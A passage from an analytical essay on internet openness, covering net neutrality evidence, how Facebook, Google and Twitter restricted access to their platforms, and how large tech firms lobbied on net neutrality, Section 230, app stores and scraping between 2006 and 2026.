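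The estimate is less certain than that range suggests. The economists describe it in the text as significant at the 5 percent level, but their table marks the main results as significant only at the 10 percent level. Correcting for a known statistical bias gives a similar figure, but with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. Another method gives reductions of roughly 43 to 58 percent. Only Australia and New Zealand never adopted such rules, and both are unusual comparison countries because they built national fibre networks with public money. The result is similar, however, when the economists use only European countries.

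The Internet Association's *An Empirical Investigation of the Impacts of Net Neutrality* reached the opposite conclusion for the United States, finding that the FCC's orders of 2010 and 2015 did not slow investment compared with other rich countries. The association was the trade body of the large internet companies, which wanted the rules, so its finding warrants the same caution as a cable company's.

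Even if Briglauer and colleagues are right, they have measured a harm from net neutrality, and they say this doesn't settle whether the rules are worthwhile. The dependence claim concerns a benefit, the number of new services, on which they found very little research. One study they list, by Layton, compared app downloads in Denmark and the Netherlands and concluded against the rules, but it had no method for isolating their effect. Another found that neutrality encourages people to provide content but also increases congestion and leaves consumers worse off. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of net neutrality on new services, as the Bell studies did for patents.

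### The case for letting owners keep control

Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, thinks that control by network owners has often been good for innovation. In *Modular Confines of Mobile Networks* (2011), he argues that vertical coordination in mobile phones made consumers better off. A new mobile service may need changes to the network, the handset and the software at the same time, and no supplier will invest unless it expects the others to. A company that controls several layers can coordinate these changes and keep enough of the profit to pay for them. Hazlett points to Japan, where operators bundled phones and services tightly and had some of the most advanced mobile technology in the world.

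*Walled Garden Rivalry* (Hazlett, Teece and Waverman, 2011) describes carriers that have to compete for subscribers and form alliances with platforms such as BlackBerry, the iPhone and Android. In this account, competition gives the owners of closed systems a reason to treat developers and customers well, because those who are treated badly can move to another system. By the same reasoning, a rule that forced every network to be open in the same way would stop companies from finding out which arrangement works best.

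Boudreau's finding on system-wide innovations supports the part of Hazlett's argument about coordination, and the App Store supports the part about rivalry, since Apple let outsiders in without a legal duty. The main evidence against Hazlett is that American carriers were already competing with one another in 2007, when Wu listed the features they had crippled, and competition had not stopped them. It took a strong newcomer at a different layer to loosen their control. Techdirt's *Do Walled Gardens Promote Innovation?* also disputed Hazlett's suggestion that the BlackBerry and iPhone came first to American networks because those networks were closed. It argued that a simpler explanation is that both manufacturers are North American. But it agreed with him that the government should not require wireless networks to be open.

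Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that uniform rules can entrench the largest networks. If every provider must carry all traffic in the same way, customers can choose only by price and size, and the biggest provider usually wins on both. Without such rules, a smaller network might survive by specialising, for example in fast responses for games or strong security for banks. Yoo therefore wants regulators to concentrate on the layer with the least competition, usually the line into the home, and to ask whether a rule makes it easier to build a competing one. He would judge suspicious practices case by case instead of banning them in advance.

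His test is sensible, and the figures for British cable show how much a second network can be worth. But specialised networks would make more work for developers. If each network handled traffic differently, a founder would have to adapt a service to many of them or negotiate with their owners, which Google could do far more easily than a start-up could. Case-by-case enforcement has a similar drawback, as YouTube's six-year wait for its ruling against Viacom suggests. Yoo also assumes that smaller networks exist to specialise. In much of Britain, they existed because the regulator had made BT let competitors use its lines, and those competitors sold faster connections over them than BT did.

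## How successful platforms restricted access to their own systems

Facebook and Google opened their systems voluntarily while they were trying to win users, unlike BT, which shared its lines because a regulator ordered it to. Facebook let outside developers build on its social network, and Google published the code for its Android phone software. Both companies later restricted these systems.

### Why owners open early and restrict later

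A new platform has few users and little for them to do. Outside developers can supply complements, products that make another product more valuable, as games do for a phone. Complements attract users, and users attract more developers. Many platforms also have network effects, where each person gets more from the service as more people join. At this stage, the owner has good reason to admit developers for free, even those whose products overlap with its own.

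Once most potential users have joined a platform, an outside app can bring in few new ones but can still draw existing ones away. Suppose a social network could eventually reach 100 million people, and an outside app persuades 2 percent of non-members to join but causes 1 percent of members to leave. With 5 million members, the network gains 1.9 million people and loses 50,000. With 80 million members, it gains 400,000 and loses 800,000. Growth alone can therefore give the owner a reason to restrict the same app, even if its views on openness haven't changed.

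Users can leave when a platform's owner tightens its terms, but switching costs discourage them. *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on Facebook, describes these costs as time and annoyance more than money. Someone who changes social networks has to rebuild a list of friends and repost old photographs.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, followed a similar sequence with advertising. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the company launched new features with few advertisements and added more once people were using them. The share of advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. Users tolerated this quite easily. A test group shown no advertisements spent only 7 percent more time on the site.

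### Facebook's platform

Facebook launched its platform in May 2007, giving developers free access to build games and quizzes that ran inside its site. In 2010 the company extended the platform to outside websites and phone apps. One API, Find Friends, let someone who had just installed a chess app see which Facebook friends already used it and invite others. By May 2013 more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to Facebook. The apps and websites gained users, and Facebook gained traffic and a great deal of information about what people did outside Facebook.

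At first Facebook welcomed developers of competing apps. It then changed its rules several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | Apps inside Facebook may not link to or promote apps on competing social platforms |
| 2012 | Developers may not export Facebook users' data to a competing social network without permission |
| 2013 | Developers may not use the platform to promote, or export data to, a product that replicates a core Facebook product without permission |
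| April 2014 | Facebook announces that apps will lose access to data about users' friends, with a year's grace for existing apps |
| December 2018 | Facebook drops the 2013 rule on core products |

In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for short videos, and a Facebook employee suggested shutting off Vine's access to Find Friends. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." That December Facebook also cut off Circle, a local social network. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day before the cutoff and nearly none after it. *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, repeats these figures, but the judge had to assume at that stage that the FTC's allegations were true. If they are, Circle's growth depended almost entirely on Facebook.

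Zuckerberg's reply became public through a lawsuit. Six4Three, a small developer, had made an app called Pikinis that searched a user's friends' photos for pictures of them in swimsuits. The company sued when Facebook cut off access to friends' data. Damian Collins, who chaired a British parliamentary committee, obtained documents from the case and published 223 pages in December 2018. Collins concluded in his *Summary of key issues from the Six4Three files* that Facebook had made the 2014 changes partly to raise more revenue from large developers, and that it had let some companies keep full access to friends' data. These included Netflix and Airbnb, according to Tempo's *Facebook Gave Data on User's Friends to Certain Companies* (2018).

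Facebook replied in its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) that Six4Three had picked documents that told only one side of the story, and that the extensions had been short and had given developers time to update their apps. Computer Weekly and NBC News later obtained more than 7,000 pages from the same lawsuit. Computer Weekly reported that the pages barely mention privacy, and that when they do, it is often as an afterthought or a public justification for a commercial decision. The larger collection makes Facebook's complaint about selective evidence less convincing, though it still comes from one lawsuit by a hostile developer.

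### Privacy and competition

Facebook had a serious privacy problem. In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, put a personality quiz on the platform, and he later passed data from it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook (2018) told German parliamentary committees that 65 people in Germany had installed the quiz and that another 309,815 there may have been affected because they were friends of someone who had. The company put the worldwide total at up to 87 million.

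The 2014 change ended the type of access that Kogan had used. It came almost four years before newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018, so the scandal cannot have caused it. The scandal did lead Facebook to restrict several more APIs that April, which also made the site harder for honest researchers to study.

Privacy explains the 2014 rule much better than the 2013 one. A rule to protect friends' data should depend on what data an app takes, and should apply to Netflix as well as to a small developer, but the 2013 rule depended on whether the app competed with Facebook. The *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022), filed in support of Facebook by the Washington think tank ITIF, defended the 2013 rule on commercial grounds. It argued that Facebook did not want to help rivals copy its core functions, least of all for free, and that this was "rational competition".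 ITIF and Facebook's critics thus largely agree about the motive, but not about whether the law should forbid such a rule.

### What American courts decided

In December 2020 the FTC and 46 states separately sued Facebook over its platform rules and its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg dismissed both suits in June 2021 but let the FTC refile. He held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to connect its product to its competitors' products. He wrote that Facebook might have broken the law when it cut off some individual competitors, but those cut-offs had happened in 2013, and the FTC could seek an order only against a current or imminent violation.

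The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the states' suit in April 2023. It relied on *Trinko*, a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court found that antitrust law did not require Verizon to give rivals good service on its local telephone network. The judges feared that a rule requiring companies to help competitors would leave courts managing those companies' business affairs.

Firms are generally free to refuse to deal with competitors, but one exception comes close to what Facebook did. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a joint ticket with a smaller neighbour, because it had given up a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor. ITIF argued that Facebook gave up no profit because access to its platform was free, but this overlooks the users and data Facebook received in return. The appeals court relied on the narrower point that the exception did not cover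 apps Facebook had not dealt with before.

The appeals court also called the seven apps that the states named "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 10 million on the platform. But nearly all of those 10 million complemented the platform, and the relevant number is how many potential competitors lost access. The court argued more persuasively that by 2023 the banned apps had closed or changed their business, so an order to readmit them would have achieved little.

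Boasberg (2024), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, ruled for Meta on the FTC's remaining claims about access to its platform, so the trial in spring 2025 concerned Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He ruled for Meta again on 18 November 2025. The FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, but Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in that market. Excluding YouTube raised Meta's share to 54 percent by the FTC expert's measure, which Boasberg still considered too low to show a monopoly.

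The judgment leaves open whether Meta had a monopoly in 2013 and whether cutting off Vine harmed competition. *Judge Boasberg's Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law*, a statement from the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, called instead on Congress to break up the largest technology companies. The FTC appealed. In October 2026 it was still urging the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

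The trial also produced evidence about how much the restrictions protected Facebook. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts. The restrictions may have stopped apps that worked like Facebook, but they did not stop TikTok, which chooses videos by predicting what each viewer will like and so could grow without the lists of friends that Facebook had withheld from Vine.

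### Android

Google gave away more than Facebook did. It bought the company Android in 2005 and published the phone software's code in October 2008, under an open-source licence it could not revoke. Apple was already selling the iPhone, and Google wanted its search engine on other companies' phones. Free software gave manufacturers such as Samsung and HTC a reason to choose Android.

Google kept its own Android apps proprietary, including the Play app store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube. A manufacturer that wanted the Play store had to install a set of Google's apps, including its search engine, and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone with Alibaba's Aliyun system after Google objected that Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android. Amazon used its own version of Android on its Kindle Fire tablets,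 but had to do without Google's apps and run its own store.

Android's open code also became less useful on its own. Google let some of the original open apps stagnate while it developed proprietary replacements. From 2012 it put many new functions for developers, such as location and notifications, into a closed component called Google Play Services. Anyone can still copy the open code, but a manufacturer that uses only that code gets a phone on which many popular apps may not work properly, because they rely on Play Services.

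Google argued that its agreements stopped Android from splitting into incompatible versions, which would have made more work for developers. Compatibility does benefit developers, who can write one app for phones from hundreds of companies. But the argument is a weaker defence of the ban on selling even one unapproved device, because Samsung could not try an alternative on one model without risking the Play store on all the others. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android in 2018. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. In the United States, a jury decided in December 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps.

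Android users could still install apps from outside the Play store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity with the company before people could install those apps on certified Android devices, which include nearly all Android phones sold outside China. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule to other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in apps from its store.

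F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free apps, said the rule would end the project because it could neither make its developers register nor register their apps itself. In November 2025 Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after seeing warnings. Google's plan is looser than Apple's system because it checks developers' identities but does not review their apps. Under the plan, however, developers normally need an account with Google to reach Android users, even if they avoid Google's store. The rule can both reduce fraud and strengthen Google's position, so the malware figures are not enough to establish why Google adopted it.

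### Twitter and XMPP

Twitter opened its API in 2006, and for several years many people read Twitter through apps that other companies had written. In 2010 Twitter bought one of the best, Tweetie, and turned it into its official app. By then Twitter was selling advertisements, which outside apps did not have to show. In August 2012 it announced that any new outside app for reading Twitter would need its permission to have more than 100,000 users.

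In January 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter cut off the remaining apps without warning and then changed its terms to forbid them. It soon ended most free use of the API. The cheapest paid plan cost $100 a month, and press reports put the price of large-scale access at $42,000 a month or more. The 2012 restriction fits the usual pattern, in which a growing platform restricts access once it no longer needs outside developers. But in 2023 Twitter was losing advertisers and short of money, so a platform may also restrict access because it is in trouble.

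XMPP is an open protocol that lets people on different messaging services write to one another, as e-mail does. Google adopted it for Google Talk in 2005, when AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo had most of the users, and connected Talk to other XMPP services in 2006. In 2013 it began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not connect to those services. Google complained that Microsoft had let its own users message Google's users without offering the same in return, and Google had struggled with spam from outside servers. Facebook let outside programs use its chat through XMPP from 2010 to 2015, but never let its users write to people on other services. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP and kept the service closed from the start.

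### Wu's two theories

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu argued that such reversals are normal in information industries, a pattern he called "the Cycle". An invention begins with amateurs and small firms. Somebody then turns it into a reliable product that the public prefers, gains control of the industry and holds back inventions that threaten it. Eventually a new technology or the government opens the industry again. In film, for example, independent producers such as Adolph Zukor resisted a group of companies that controlled the patents of Thomas Edison and others. The producers later built studios that owned production, distribution and cinemas, until the government forced them to sell the cinemas after a Supreme Court ruling in 1948.

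Facebook and Twitter fit the first half of this account well. But the Cycle includes both closing and reopening, and Wu does not say how long either should take. An industry that has stayed open for thirty years could still close, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

Wu's *The Age of Extraction* (2025) is easier to test because it is largely about prices. Wu told Turner Lee that Silicon Valley had "become the problem it was trying to solve". His book describes platforms that start by enabling other businesses and end by extracting money from them. In Feng's (2025) summary, from a review in The American Prospect, a platform first makes itself essential to transactions and hobbles or buys its rivals. It then copies successful products, locks in its partners and raises its fees.

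Amazon's marketplace is the main example. Its fees rose from about 19 percent of sellers' revenue in 2014 to an average of more than 50 percent in 2023, according to a review in Washington Monthly. Such estimates usually include storage and delivery charges, which sellers would otherwise pay to another company, so the price of access alone probably rose less. Sellers find it hard to leave because they would lose Amazon's buyers, who stay because the sellers are there.

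The same review criticizes Wu for offering little evidence from other platforms, and it suggests some. It says Uber's share of fares has risen dramatically in recent years and can reach 40 to 70 percent, which fits Wu's account. It also cites Apple's 30 percent commission, but Apple has charged that rate since the App Store opened in 2008 and halved it for most small developers in 2021. A steady price can be too high, but it doesn't show a platform moving from enabling to extracting. Kim (2026), in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, adds that Wu's evidence is mostly American.

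### Systems that stayed open

The web, e-mail and Linux have been commercially important for decades, and nobody has closed them because nobody owns them in a way that would make this possible. CERN gave up its rights to the web's original code, and anyone may run a mail server. Thousands of programmers hold the copyright in Linux, and its licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share that version's code on the same terms. Android runs on Linux, and that part remains open even on phones that come with Google's apps.

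There is therefore good evidence for the business-conduct version of the reversal claim when a system has an owner who can refuse access and profits from doing so, but the claim does not hold for all successful technologies.

A few companies can still dominate services that use open protocols. Hendrix (2025), in *The Open Internet is Dead. What Comes Next?*, interviewed Mallory Knodel of the Social Web Foundation, who said that people can change internet providers far more easily than they can leave a service like Amazon. In e-mail, the large providers' spam filters decide which messages reach the inbox. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their messages are genuine. This burdens small organisations, but senders who meet the requirements can still reach Gmail's users, whereas Circle had no comparable way to regain access to Facebook's users.

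Companies that have closed one system sometimes open another. Meta launched Threads in 2023 to compete with Twitter, and in 2024 it began connecting Threads to ActivityPub, an open protocol that lets users of different social networks follow one another. As the newcomer in that market, Meta had more to gain from outside users than when it cut off Vine.

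## What the large internet firms lobbied for, 2006 to 2026

Facebook did not need a government's help to cut off Vine, but the reversal claim also concerns what firms asked governments to do. Letters, official filings and testimony record much of this, but less of what lobbyists said in private meetings.

People who claim that the large internet firms turned against openness often treat three kinds of behaviour as one. A firm opposes openness when it asks a government to reject or repeal an openness rule. A firm that stops campaigning for a rule makes repeal easier, but its silence is weaker evidence of a change of mind. A firm may also support a rule that costs every firm money, which can hurt smaller competitors whether or not it intends to.

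Large firms often lobby through trade associations, whose statements don't always match what each member wants. The Internet Association represented companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook from 2012 to 2021. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is much older and has many of the same members.

### Net neutrality: from the 2006 letter to the Verizon deal

On 5 April 2006 the chief executives of Amazon, eBay, Google, IAC, Microsoft and Yahoo wrote to the chairman of the House committee preparing a telecommunications bill. Eight months earlier, the FCC had decided to release telephone companies from their duty to sell DSL transmission to rivals. Bezos, Diller and colleagues (2006) wrote that regulatory safeguards had until then protected consumers' choice of online services, and that "innovation without permission" had produced enormous economic growth. They asked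 for rules that were "meaningful and readily enforceable".

Paul Misener, who ran Amazon's public policy work, warned at a hearing on the bill that telephone and cable companies would "fundamentally alter the Internet in America" unless Congress stopped them, according to InternetNews' *‘Clear And Present Danger’ For Telecom Reform Bill*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Christian Coalition took the same side, and the bill failed that year.

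The letter's signers included young firms that seem to have been defending the openness they had grown on. Microsoft also signed, although it had grown by selling PC software and was already one of the most valuable companies in the world.

By 2010 Google was willing to compromise. In April a court had overturned the FCC's order against Comcast, which put the agency's power to enforce its openness principles in doubt. In August Google and Verizon proposed a law to settle the matter. DJ Collins (2010), Google's communications director for Europe, published the companies' description of the proposal.

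For wired connections, the proposal was stricter than any rule then in force. Providers could not block lawful services or discriminate among them in ways that harmed users or competition, and the law would presume that paid priority was wrong. The FCC would act on complaints and could impose fines of up to $2 million, about ten minutes of Verizon's revenue that year. For wireless connections, providers would only have to disclose how they managed traffic. Providers could also sell "differentiated" services outside ordinary internet access, such as health monitoring or games.

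The companies justified the wireless exception by saying that the mobile market was more competitive and still changing quickly. Google (2010) added that Congress could step in later, and that Verizon's new 4G network would operate under openness conditions that Google had helped persuade the FCC to adopt. *Experts Divided Over Google-Verizon Net Proposal* (MIT Technology Review, 2010) reported that some critics thought the loopholes would let internet providers or large web companies gain an unfair advantage. Google had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Verizon, which was selling phones that ran Android.

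The proposal never became law, but the FCC made a similar distinction between fixed and mobile service in its first binding rules that December. Mobile carriers could not block websites, or apps that competed with their own calling services, but the ban on unreasonable discrimination applied only to fixed lines.

### How the rules came and went

| Date | Decision | Federal rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
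| December 2010 | FCC adopts its first binding rules | No blocking or unreasonable discrimination on fixed lines, lighter rules for mobile |
| January 2014 | D.C. Circuit rules largely for Verizon in *Verizon v. FCC* | Disclosure only |
| February 2015 | FCC classifies broadband as a telecommunications service | No blocking, slowing or paid priority, on fixed or mobile networks |
| June 2016 | D.C. Circuit upholds the 2015 order | Unchanged |
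| December 2017 | FCC votes to repeal the 2015 rules | Disclosure only, from June 2018 |
| October 2019 | D.C. Circuit upholds the repeal but rejects the FCC's blanket ban on state rules | Disclosure only |
| April 2024 | FCC votes to restore the 2015 rules | Disclosure only, because a court suspended the order before it took effect |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit strikes down the 2024 order | Disclosure only |

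The FCC's difficulty began in 2002, when it classified cable broadband as an information service. Under the Communications Act, it may impose common carriage only on telecommunications services. In *Verizon v. FCC*, the judges accepted that broadband providers had the means and the motive to discriminate, but they struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because these amounted to common carriage for a service that the FCC itself had classified as an information service.

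The agency could therefore write weaker rules or change broadband's category. In 2015, under Wheeler, it moved broadband into Title II, the part of the Act that governs common carriers. Two years later, under a Republican chairman, it moved broadband back.

Courts upheld both decisions under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the Sixth Circuit then became the first court to decide for itself how the law classified broadband. It held that a broadband provider offers customers the "capability" of obtaining information from others, which matches the Act's definition of an information service.

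After that ruling, a new FCC majority can't simply restore the rules. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced in August that the organisations defending the 2024 order would not appeal. Congress could still change the law, and California, Washington and New York have their own rules. The FCC probably cannot override those, since appeals courts have held that it may not block state rules in an area where it has no authority.

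### From campaigning to silence

The firms were still campaigning in 2014, when Google, Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and about a hundred others told the FCC that new tolls for carrying traffic would be "a grave threat to the Internet". Fortune (2014) reported that Engine Advocacy, which represents smaller internet companies, had asked the FCC to use Title II as the remedy, but the Internet Association had not yet done so.

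When the FCC adopted Title II in February 2015, Google made no statement of its own, and the association called the decision "a welcome step". Newmyer (2015), in *Why big tech isn’t celebrating its big victory on net neutrality*, attributed this to Google having grown up. Executives had misgivings about parts of the plan, and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had reportedly told a White House contact that President Obama was wrong to endorse it. Wu told Newmyer that "the bigger Google gets, the less it has to gain from net neutrality". Schmidt's reported remark is the closest any of these firms came to opposing the rules, but it was private and concerned the legal method.

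Netflix had good reason to care about the rules, because in early 2014 it began paying Comcast for a connection that would carry its videos without delays. By May 2017, when the FCC was preparing to repeal the 2015 order, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, was much less concerned. Consumerist's *Netflix Doesn’t Care As Much About Net Neutrality Anymore* (2017) quotes him as saying that neutrality was "not our primary battle at this point". He said that Netflix "had to carry the water" while it was small and growing, and that other companies should now lead. According to Fortune's *Netflix CEO Reed Hastings* (2018), he also said that Netflix was "big enough to get the deals we want".

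Hastings gave the clearest statement of the growth explanation from any of these firms, but he did not call for repeal. In the same conversation, he said that Netflix opposed the change and was supporting the rules through the Internet Association. Two weeks later, the company wrote on Twitter that it would "never outgrow the fight" (Fortune, 2017).

Other large firms also said little in public but still supported the rules in official proceedings. GeekWire searched more than 20 million comments to the FCC and found filings from Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, all in favour of keeping enforceable rules. Microsoft argued that internet companies were "just as dependent today on an open internet as they always have been". The Internet Association urged the FCC to keep the 2015 order, and after the vote it joined the legal action to restore the rules, according to Fortune (2018).

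The firms had both commercial and political reasons to keep quiet. Officials at several companies said net neutrality was no longer a priority, according to the Benton Institute's *Internet's biggest players duck net neutrality fight*, and many of the companies thought repeal would do them little harm. Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford, said in Stanford CIS's *Where Were Netflix and Google in the Net-Neutrality Fight?* that such companies could pay for fast lanes and had "the clout" to get a better rate than others. Axios' *The rift between tech firms and activists* (2017) reported that staff working for Republican leaders had warned the companies to temper their activism.

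The large firms' silence still hurt start-ups, which had less money for lawyers and lobbyists than Google did and more to lose if internet providers began to charge for priority.

In December 2023, when the FCC proposed restoring the rules, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2023) supported Title II and the bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority. CCIA's members included Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta, according to the Arizona Digital Free Press. These companies were by then among the largest in the world, and CCIA asked for stricter rules than the Internet Association had been willing to request in May 2014.

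In the same filing, CCIA opposed any extension of the rules to other services. The FCC had asked whether its definition of broadband excluded web hosting, data storage and virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. CCIA answered that it did, because such services use transmission rather than provide it. It also objected to using the new classification against unwanted texts sent through internet messaging services. Amazon and Google sell hosting and storage, and Meta owns WhatsApp. The legal distinction between using and providing transmission is old, close to the line between basic and enhanced services in Computer II, and there are good reasons for it. It also leaves CCIA's members free of the duties they wanted for broadband providers.

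### Section 230

In 2017 Congress considered removing Section 230's protection from sites that helped sex traffickers. The Internet Association opposed the Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), in August. It switched sides in November, after the bill's sponsors changed some of the wording. The association's president said in its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise* that the changes would help victims and "protect good actors in the ecosystem". Facebook endorsed the bill a few days later. In December the association also backed an amended version of the House bill, FOSTA. Congress passed a law combining the two bills in early 2018.

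Smaller firms were less pleased with the sex trafficking bill. Engine and NetChoice, another trade group, were "scrambling to halt or water down the legislation", according to Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry*. Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?* argued that small sites, unlike Facebook and Google, could not cope with the consequences. The classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States within days of the Senate's vote in March 2018.

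Facebook and the association supported a costly rule, but the evidence points mainly to political motives. The Hill's *Facebook backs Senate sex trafficking bill* noted that the association reversed its position after lawmakers questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter for two days about Russian disinformation. Reason (2018) quotes a New York Times report, based on two congressional staff members and three industry officials, that Facebook hoped its support would repair relations with both parties. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) discusses a Bloomberg account in which Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the decision herself. None of this shows that Facebook wanted to burden small sites, though it could see that the law might do so.

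The industry also still supported Section 230. On the day the Senate passed the bill, the association called the section "the key tool" that let companies remove harmful material.

Facebook went further in March 2021. Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, proposed that Congress grant platforms immunity for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they showed that they had adequate systems for finding and removing it. A platform would not be liable merely because its systems missed a particular post. A third party could define what counted as adequate, in proportion to the platform's size.

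Facebook already had what the proposal would require. Zuckerberg told the committee that more than 35,000 people worked on safety and security at the company. If the simplest acceptable system cost $1 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would have to spend half its revenue on it, while Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion. A small site would also face legal risk if it could not prove that its system was good enough.

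Zuckerberg had asked for the standard to be adjusted to a platform's size, which would reduce this advantage. Next TV's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he explained his concern for smaller platforms by imagining Facebook facing a wave of lawsuits when it was new. The amount of protection small sites got would have depended on details he left to Congress and the third party.

Google disagreed with him. At the same hearing, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, warned that changing the law would force services to "over-filter" what users posted or not filter it at all, according to Fortune (2021).

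### Interoperability and app stores

The broadband and Section 230 debates concerned rules that had helped the firms. In 2021 and 2022 Congress considered bills that would have required the firms themselves to carry or connect to other companies' services. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. The Open App Markets Act would have required Apple and Google to let users install other app stores and let developers use other payment systems. The ACCESS Act would have required large platforms to work with competing services and let users move their data to those services.

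Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta lobbied against the bills. Apple said apps from outside its store would put users' privacy and security at risk, Google said the rules would damage search, and Amazon warned it might have to change its Prime delivery service. Committees in both chambers approved bills by modest to large majorities, but neither chamber held a final vote on any of the three.

Microsoft supported the Open App Markets Act. It had little share of the phone market and wanted to sell games to people with iPhones and Android phones. In February 2022 it published principles for app stores, but said it would not yet apply all of them to its own store on the Xbox console.

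The European Union went ahead with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Most of the duties took effect in March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, one of them requires Apple to give other businesses free and effective access to hardware and software features that its operating systems control. Without some of these features, for example, another company's headphones or smart glasses can't work as smoothly with an iPhone as Apple's own products do.

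By December 2024 Meta had made 15 requests under this rule, more than any other company, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Meta is Making Unreasonable Interoperability Requests Under Europe's DMA Requirements* (2024). Apple said many of them had nothto do with Meta's glasses and headsets, and that granting them all could let Meta's apps read messages on a user's phone. Computing's *Apple and Meta square off in DMA row over privacy and interoperability* quotes Meta's reply that Apple defended anticompetitive behaviour "on privacy grounds that have no basis in reality".

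Facebook, now Meta, cited privacy when it cut developers off from friends' data in 2014. A decade later it dismissed the same reason when Apple gave it. Both companies' positions had some basis, Apple's because of Cambridge Analytica and Meta's because Apple sells devices that compete with the ones Meta wanted to connect. In November 2023 Meta also went to court to challenge the Digital Markets Act's application to Messenger and Facebook Marketplace.

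In September 2025, Apple (2025) wrote in its response to the Commission's first review of the DMA that the law "should be repealed" and replaced by something more suitable. Failing that, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce the law instead of the Commission, with a duty to involve data protection and cybersecurity authorities. It blamed the law for delays to new features in Europe, such as live translation through AirPods. A Commission spokesman said there was "absolutely no intention" of repealing the DMA, according to the Associated Press' *Apple says EU's sweeping digital rules delay new features for Europeans*. Gallagher's (2025) *Apple goes on the legal offensive against EU Digital Markets Act* reported that in October Apple was contesting the law before the EU's General Court.

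This is plainly opposition. But Apple had controlled which apps people could install on the iPhone since the day the App Store opened, so it had not grown on an open iPhone and then closed it.

### Scraping public data

Scraping means using a program to copy information from websites. Google's crawler does this, and site owners tolerate it. A start-up can do the same with data that a larger company displays publicly. The main disputes over scraping have taken place in court, so they show what firms asked of judges rather than of legislators.

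hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In May 2017 LinkedIn, which Microsoft had bought the year before, told it to stop. LinkedIn relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids access to a computer "without authorization". hiQ sued and won an order that kept its access open while the case continued.

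A federal appeals court upheld that order in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, again in April 2022. The judges reasoned that the law's language fits computers that require a password, not public profiles that anyone with a browser may view. They also worried that a ruling for LinkedIn would let companies like it decide who may use data that they display publicly but do not own.

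hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping. A scraper of public pages may therefore be safe from the hacking law and still lose under contract law.

Other firms' positions followed their business needs. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, supported hiQ. Craigslist, which has tried for years to stop others from copying its listings, supported LinkedIn. Meta sued the scraping company Bright Data in 2023 for copying data from Facebook and Instagram, although Meta had paid Bright Data to collect data from other websites. In December 2025 Google, whose search engine depends on copying other people's pages, sued SerpApi for scraping Google's search results.

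### Growth or self-interest by layer

The table lists the main positions. The last column shows which layer the rule would open and whether the firm sells that layer or relies on others for it.

| Firm | Year | Issue | Direction | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | 2006 | Net neutrality law | For | Broadband (others') |
| Google | 2010 | Proposal with Verizon | For on wired lines, mostly against on wireless | Broadband (others') |
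| Google | 2015 | Title II order | Silent in public | Broadband (mostly others') |
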